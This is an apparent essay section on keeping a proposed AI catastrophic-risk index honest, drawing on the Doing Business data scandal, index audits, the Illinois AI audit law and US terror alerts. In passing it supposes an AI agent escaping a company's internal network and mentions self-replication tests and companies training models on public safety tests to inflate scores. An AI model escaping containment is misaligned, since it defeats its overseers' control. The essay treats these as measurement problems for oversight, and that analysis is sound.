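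In October 2017 the draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and senior Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months. The day after a manager sent the draft to the printer, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. She asked for a calculation using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but this method would also have raised rival countries. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the previous edition, suggests that the staff may have proposed the method as passive resistance (Romer, in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*).

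The team's managers then looked for individual figures they could defend changing. According to Machen and colleagues, the managers worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, and chose three. One was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had a similar law, so changing the score wouldn't affect any other country's score. The three changes put China back at 78th.

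The 2020 edition contained improper changes to the data of three more countries. The investigators found that Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, wanted Jordan removed from first place among the most improved countries. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes it made to do so concerned a tax that the United Arab Emirates also had, so the team altered that country's data too, though its rank stayed the same. Djankov also distrusted Azerbaijan's government and had the team leave out three of the country's reforms. He then brought forward a change in how the report scored protection for minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

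After the World Bank corrected the data, China ranked 85th, Saudi Arabia was no longer the top improver and Azerbaijan was among the top ten, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

The people accused disputed much of this. Georgieva told Devex (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Djankov denied any part in the 2018 changes and said he didn't remember an email in which he had called them "excellent work". He defended the new investor score as more accurate but admitted he may have introduced it too soon. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to raise it, and the investigators found no proof he had ordered improper changes. Georgieva had since become head of the International Monetary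 Fund. Its board reviewed the matter in October 2021, said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in her post.

Staff had reported the changes in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. That December, the Bank still planned to publish it (World Bank, 2020). The Bank closed Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings, and promised a new approach (Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report*, 2021).

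### Why the safeguards failed

The World Bank's Doing Business report had several safeguards. Three people in turn were supposed to approve each figure, and software locked the data before managers across the Bank reviewed the draft. But *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, found that eleven users could lift the lock without alerting a manager or leaving a record.

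Stricter use of the three-person check would not have prevented all nine irregular changes, because five of them had passed all three checks. Staff had skipped the check for 37% of the topics reviewed in the 2018 edition but for almost none in the 2020 edition, which still contained the Saudi, Emirati and Azerbaijani changes.

The reviewers worked for the people who wanted the changes. Nine of the 15 staff members the auditors interviewed said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had manipulated it. Employees told WilmerHale that they feared for their jobs, and some short-term consultants also risked losing the right to stay in the United States. Many of the report's rules were unwritten, so staff couldn't point to the rule a manager was breaking.

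A public log might have exposed the irregular changes. Across three editions, the team altered 112 figures after the Bank-wide review, and the nine irregular changes were the only ones without a properly documented reason.

The Bank promised written approval for late changes, automatic alerts when someone lifted the lock, and public explanations of scores, but it closed the report before applying these reforms to a new edition. The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and publishes detailed data that outsiders can use to recalculate the scores. It scores countries by topic and leaves out the overall ranking, which was the figure governments lobbied over most, but an AI index with a headline number can't leave that number out.

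The team that maintains an AI risk index could publish a hash of its draft before any manager or funder sees the result. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single figure in the file produces a different code. If the team later releases the draft with the final version, anyone can confirm that the draft is the original and see every change made since.

### What a statistical audit can check

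The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, audits indices built by other organisations, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index. It also audited INFORM, although it had developed that index's method itself. Its statisticians check how an index treats missing and extreme values, whether the inputs in each group belong together, and how much the results depend on the formula. It also offers a tool, COIN, that lets others run similar checks.

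The Global Index on Responsible AI had a "pre-audit" that used an adapted version of COIN. Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent but don't name the auditor in their account of it. Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved by ten or more places when the auditor set missing values to zero, so their ranks may partly depend on how the index fills gaps in its data. South Africa ranked 77th, but other reasonable formulas put it anywhere from 48th to 79th. That range leaves out geometric means, which changed the rankings the most.

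Such an audit takes the data as given, so it would almost certainly have missed the Doing Business changes. Three altered figures for China hardly affect any correlation. Checking random figures against their sources wouldn't have helped much either. Doing Business used about 490,000 data points a year. Even if all nine irregular changes had been in one edition, a random sample of 500 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Checking the 112 late changes would have found all nine.

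A statistical audit also cannot establish that an index measures what it is named for. An audit of a world danger index would have much less data to work with, because a monthly index provides only 12 readings a year, while a ranking of 135 countries provides 135 scores to compare.

### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

Some evidence would help attackers if the keepers published it, such as a workable design for a pathogen or a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of that cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the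 discoveries.

Those dates matter to an index. If a model found the weaknesses in August, the readings for September to November may have been too low, but without the date its keepers can't correct them. Official descriptions were little help. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while it and two other agencies said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, 2026).

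One solution is to seal the data and let cleared auditors inspect it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An auditor could do this in a closed room and publish only the result. Subtler findings may need a machine-checked proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

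Readers would still have to trust the auditors, and confidentiality terms could stop auditors from warning people. Rep. Gottheimer objected to terms that kept companies testing the Mythos model from sharing the security flaws they found (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*). An auditor's contract should state whom the auditor may warn.

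The keepers could also publish a range that includes the estimate based on sealed evidence. Suppose public evidence puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 0.05%, and sealed evidence raises it to 0.12%. The keepers could publish 0.05% to 0.2% without revealing where in that range their estimate lies. Attackers might still learn where to look if the range suddenly widens, so the keepers should update it only on fixed dates.

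Delayed release works when people can fix the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to unaffected cryptography by mid-2027, and the keepers could release the evidence once most other organisations have done the same. A pathogen design has no comparable fix and might have to stay sealed permanently.

In the best arrangement, the keepers would immediately publish a range and a fingerprint of the sealed file, and auditors from two organisations would check that the file supports the range. If the keepers later released the file, the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it.

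### The Illinois audits

Auditors also need access to the companies' evidence. METR could review Anthropic's unpublished risk report only because the company agreed. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the act, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

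The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows the full findings.

The audits will test whether a company complies with the act, and a company with a weak safety framework could pass by following that framework. But the audited requirements include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An auditor could compare what a company tells the public about that risk with what it writes internally. When an auditor confirms a company's figures, the people who maintain an index could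 narrow the range they assign to those figures, though a new model may be months old before an audit covers it.

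## Keeping advocacy and commercial interests from moving the number

An auditor can confirm that an index's publishers followed their method, but the method can still favor their cause. Advocacy groups already publish some AI scores, so it matters whether an index can serve a cause and still be accurate.

The statistician Andrea Saltelli, who worked on composite indices at the European Commission, thinks advocacy is one of their proper uses. *Of apples and oranges* (Saltelli, 2006) describes a range of indices, from those academics build for other academics to reveal something that isn't obvious in the raw data, to those campaigners build to win headlines for a cause. Saltelli argues that an index lets people base a political story on measurements.

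The main example in *Composite indicators for advocacy* (Saltelli, 2005) is the European Union's Lisbon programme of economic reform. The programme's opponents had memorable lines, such as the claim that EU budget rules strangled economies. The European Commission had a table of 14 indicators for 15 countries, with some results shaded as good or bad but no total or ranking. According to Saltelli, the Financial Times sorted the countries into leaders, a middle group and laggards, probably using that table. Campaigners and journalists will likewise quote numbers about AI whether or not anyone builds a careful index.

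Saltelli also accepts that people can misuse an index to support a policy they have already chosen, especially if they hide how they built it. *Quantitative Storytelling in the Making of a Composite Indicator* (Kuc-Czarnecka, Lo Piano and Saltelli, 2020) argues that no index is neutral, because its makers' values affect the choice of inputs and weights. It criticises pretending otherwise as "stealth advocacy", a term from the political scientist Roger Pielke, and calls for developers to state their values openly.

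However, stating values doesn't limit how much they can change the number. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, point out that the two halves of the Environmental Performance Index were weighted equally in 2010 but 30% and 70% in 2012. A country that scored 80 on the first half and 40 on the second would have dropped from 60 to 52 with no change in its environment. The people who maintain an AI index can reasonably use their values to decide what it measures, but after that only evidence should change the number.

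### How an index drifts upward

The Doomsday Clock has moved toward midnight 12 times and away from it once since 1991. This could be because the danger has grown or because the standards of the board that sets the clock have gradually shifted. To tell which, an outsider needs evidence that would look different in each case.

The choice of panel members can make the number drift, since worried people are more likely to join and members tend to recommend people they respect. Suppose five members put the yearly hazard at 0.05% and five put it at 0.55%, so the mean is 0.30%. If two of the less worried members retire and two people who share the higher estimate replace them, the mean rises to 0.40%, although nobody has changed their mind. A rise in the panel's figure without a rise among the members who stayed is a sign of this drift, because at least some of them should have raised their estimates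 if the danger had grown.

The index can also drift when its keepers add new threats. One sign of this is that the total rises while a score for the original threats alone stays flat. Some additions are justified because new dangers appear, so the keepers should also publish the candidates they rejected. If they added six worsening measures and rejected six equally relevant ones that were improving, their choice of measures probably explains much of the rise.

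Raising a warning level attracts more publicity than lowering it, which creates an incentive to raise it. Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro (2007), in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States*, studied how three American television networks covered official terrorism alerts. All 23 reports of a raised alert were lead stories, compared with 13% of the reports of a lowered one. A rise in the national level got an average of 5 minutes and 20 seconds of airtime, while a fall got 1 minute and 34 seconds. In May 2003 NBC led with a rise and didn't mention the fall ten days later.

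Keepers of the indicator who depend on attention may learn to announce bad news quickly and save good news for the annual report. If nearly all their unscheduled updates raise the indicator while the scheduled readings stay flat or fall back, publicity is probably affecting the timing, because a real rise would still show at the next scheduled reading.

Forecasts for a fixed date allow a stricter test. If the keepers expect next year's evidence to raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 3%, they should already say 3%. Good forecasters' revisions should therefore average about zero in the long run, even if the danger is growing, because their forecasts already include the growth they expect. If rises outnumber falls, the falls should be larger on average. The impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, rose for weeks and then collapsed within days. If a forecast for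 2050 creeps upward for ten years, either the world has repeatedly been worse than the keepers expected or their judgment has drifted. This test doesn't work for the yearly hazard, which can rightly rise every year if the danger is growing.

Funders can influence an index without asking for anything. Staff who need a grant renewed may guess which result would please the funder, and check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. Their short-term forecasts could reveal this. For example, if they give a 30% chance to each of 40 unrelated bad developments, such as a serious failure of a company's safeguards within six months, about 12 should happen. If only five do, the staff are probably exaggerating, because honest 30% forecasts would produce so few less than 1% of the time. If 12 or more happen, the funder's critics have a weaker case.

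Officials and experts also fear blame for missing a disaster. An official who expects 50 times as much blame for a missed attack as for a false alarm is safer issuing a warning whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The people running an index could detect this fear by asking panel members for two estimates, one published under their names and one anonymous. If only the named estimates rise, fear of blame is a likely reason, but if both rise, the members at least believe the danger has grown.

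### Companies and Goodhart's law

AI companies can move an index by changing what it measures. The common short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but university rankings show the same effect. Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues describe universities that manage their rank instead of what happens inside them. Paruolo and colleagues warn that a league table that favours large universities could tempt a government to merge some of them. The merged university would climb the table even if its students learned no more than before.

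An AI company could do something similar by training its model on the index's safety tests. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the dangerous requests in a public test and 70% of new requests of the same kind. After the company trains it on the public test, it refuses 98% of those requests but only 74% of new ones. The index would show an improvement of 28 points, although the model improved by only four points on new requests. Evaluators can detect this by keeping some requests secret and comparing the model's scores on the public and secret ones. A company can learn the secret requests from repeated testing, so evaluators have to replace them regularly, and good ones are expensive to write.

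Training on a test is legitimate when the test covers nearly every way of making a dangerous request, because a model that learns to pass it has become safer. It is a problem when the test misses much of the danger, as tests for something as varied as loss of control do.

Companies can also lobby over definitions. If an index counts only incidents that companies must report by law, any exception they win from legislators also lowers the index. For example, an exception for incidents "during testing" could remove an agent's escape from a company's internal network from the count, if the company called the whole deployment a test. The index's keepers should use their own definition and also publish the count under the legal one. A fall in both counts could be a real improvement, while a fall in the legal count alone would be the result of a change in the law.

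A company can gain from seeming safe or powerful, and it can try for both by reporting a frightening new ability together with excellent safeguards. If the company reports higher figures for both abilities and safeguards than an outside evaluator finds for the same model, its interests explain the pattern better than chance does.

Companies and campaign groups can both exaggerate public information, but companies have an advantage in any dispute about these figures because they can also choose what becomes public. Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues note that stronger players in policy debates have more data and can use it strategically.

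### The American terrorism alerts

From 2002 to 2011 the US government ran a danger index called the Homeland Security Advisory System, with five levels rising from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. According to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, the levels were meant to reflect both the probability of an attack and how serious it might be. The system began at yellow on 12 March 2002, and officials first raised it to orange that September, just before the anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks (Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System*).

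In practice the public saw two of the five national threat levels, yellow and orange. By early 2006 officials had raised and lowered the level seven times, always between those two, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The television station KION reports that it never fell below yellow. Red applied only to flights from Britain to the United States, for three days in August 2006. The Department of Homeland Security still had the airline sector at orange in November 2010.

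Many people suspected that the terror alerts helped President George W. Bush. The New York Sun's *Election Desk* describes a 2004 study by the sociologist Robb Willer, who compared 26 government warnings with 131 Gallup polls. Bush's approval rose an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning. Willer couldn't measure how long the rise lasted.

Later evidence is mixed. Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, found that orange alerts made people more concerned about an attack but had no effect on approval of President Bush. Soon after the 2001 attacks, the people most worried about terrorism were more likely to approve of him, but by the spring of 2004 they were less likely to.

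*The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates* (Willer and Adams, 2008) describes an experiment with 1,282 Americans. About half read a news report that al-Qaeda was planning a massive attack, and everyone read two unrelated articles. The report made people more concerned about security but didn't change which candidate they preferred overall. Among moderates, it reduced support for John McCain, the candidate of Bush's party. An experiment shows cause and effect better than a comparison of polls does, but Bush and the Iraq war were unpopular by 2008, so the result doesn't show how people reacted in 2002.

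*Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals* (Whitaker, 2012) found that warnings were more common when approval was weaker, and that news coverage of the administration tended to improve after them. Whitaker reads this as evidence that officials timed the alerts for political gain. If the pattern holds, it also weakens Willer's 2004 result. Approval that has just dipped often recovers anyway, so some of the 2.75 points might have come without a warning.

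The most direct claim of political pressure came from Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, in a 2009 book. Shortly before the 2004 election, Osama bin Laden released a video attacking Bush. In Ridge's account, as reported in ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level*, Attorney General John Ashcroft then urged a higher alert level and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported him, but nobody in Ridge's department agreed. Ridge wondered, "Is this about security or politics?" The level did not change. Ridge also regretted wording in an alert of 1 August 2004 that he later thought might have been political, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry?* (2009).

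Rumsfeld's spokesman called the accusations "nonsense". Frances Townsend, Bush's former domestic security adviser, told NBC Bay Area that nobody had directed Ridge to change the level. Ridge then said he hadn't meant to suggest that his colleagues were playing politics. These accounts are partly compatible because colleagues can press for a change without ordering it. Ridge, the official in charge, refused to change the level, whereas managers at the World Bank's Doing Business report gave in. But Americans had no published criteria for judging whether bin Laden's video justified an orange alert.

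The government reviewed the system in 2009. Townsend co-chaired the task force, so its criticisms can't be attributed to Bush's opponents. The task force found public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to its summary, reproduced in Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes*. Officials had relied on improvised procedures, and the level rose more easily than it fell. The Congressional Research Service (2005) had already listed vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of each change as problems.

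The task force found that the levels worked reasonably well for police forces, fire departments and companies, which had a plan for each level. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours. The government dropped them in April 2011, and alerts under the new system carry an expiry date (Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*).

### Remedies and their costs

The task force's best idea for an AI index to borrow is that a raised reading should fall by default. It proposed that a raised alert return to the normal level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that co-chair William Webster put the burden of proof on those who want to keep an alert raised.

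An AI index could apply this rule to temporary dangers. If an unpatched weakness in widely used agents raised the yearly hazard from 0.10% to 0.16%, the extra 0.06 percentage points could expire after 90 days unless the keepers showed that the weakness remained. The rule would be dangerous for lasting changes, such as the theft of a model, because the danger remains even if the following months are quiet. The keepers should state in advance what would justify a lower reading after a lasting change, such as three outside teams each spending 200 hours trying and failing to break a safeguard.

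The keepers can also set the rules for raising the reading before the data arrive. They might announce in January how much a successful self-replication test would raise it, before they know which models will pass. Because the rules could miss a new kind of danger, the keepers should be able to override them, provided they publish the reading with and without the override. If nine of ten overrides raise the reading, readers can ask why the keepers so often find the rules too mild.

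Declared sceptics on the panel would make it harder for the others to accept weak evidence because it suits them. But whoever decides how many sceptics to invite partly sets the reading. If seven members put the hazard at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.8%, the median is 0.4%. Adding two sceptics who say 0.01% lowers it to 0.3%, and adding four lowers it to 0.2%. It would be better to recruit most members without regard to their views, give the sceptics time and access to challenge the evidence, and publish their objections. Long discussion may not bring the two sides together, as the Forecasting Research Institute's study of concerned and sceptical forecasters showed.

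The people who set the reading should not also recommend policies. If a panel has campaigned for a ban on open models, its members will find it awkward to report that the danger fell without one. The terrorism alerts show the drawback of separating the two jobs, since a warning is of little use to people if it doesn't tell them what to do. A separate body could publish advice on the same day, using the panel's figures. The index would probably get less press coverage this way, because journalists like numbers that come with policy demands.

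Fixed terms would limit how long one group controls the index. Members limited to a single six-year term would have less reason to please whoever makes the appointments. Replacing a third of them every two years would leave enough continuing members to show whether a change in the reading came from the newcomers. But few people understand both frontier AI and risk estimation, and many of them work for the companies or for groups that campaign about them, so a strict limit might force the panel to replace a good member with a worse or less independent one.

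Mixed funding reduces the power of any one donor. If nobody provides more than 20% of the budget, the keepers can lose an angry donor and still pay most of their staff. But five foundations that share a view of AI make the index hardly more independent than one would. Adding money from AI companies would introduce a second bias without reliably cancelling the first. Money paid several years in advance gives better protection, because a donor can't withdraw it after an unwelcome reading, but it is harder to raise, especially for a new index.

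A rival team with its own members, funders and methods could provide the broadest check, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same public evidence. Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues explore a similar idea, asking whether one index can tell "more than one story" for people who accept the same statistics but disagree about what matters. Suppose the main index rises from 0.2% to 0.4% over three years. If the rival team's estimate also doubles, from 0.05% to 0.1%, the teams disagree about the level but agree about the trend, which makes drift a less likely explanation. If the rival team's estimate stays flat, the main index's keepers should have to explain the difference.

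Two teams cost nearly twice as much as one, and campaigners and companies would each quote the figure they preferred. The teams might also copy each other to avoid looking foolish, or exaggerate their differences to justify their funding. They could limit copying by submitting sealed readings before either is published. A yearly comparison would be enough to catch slow drift and would cost much less than a second monthly index.
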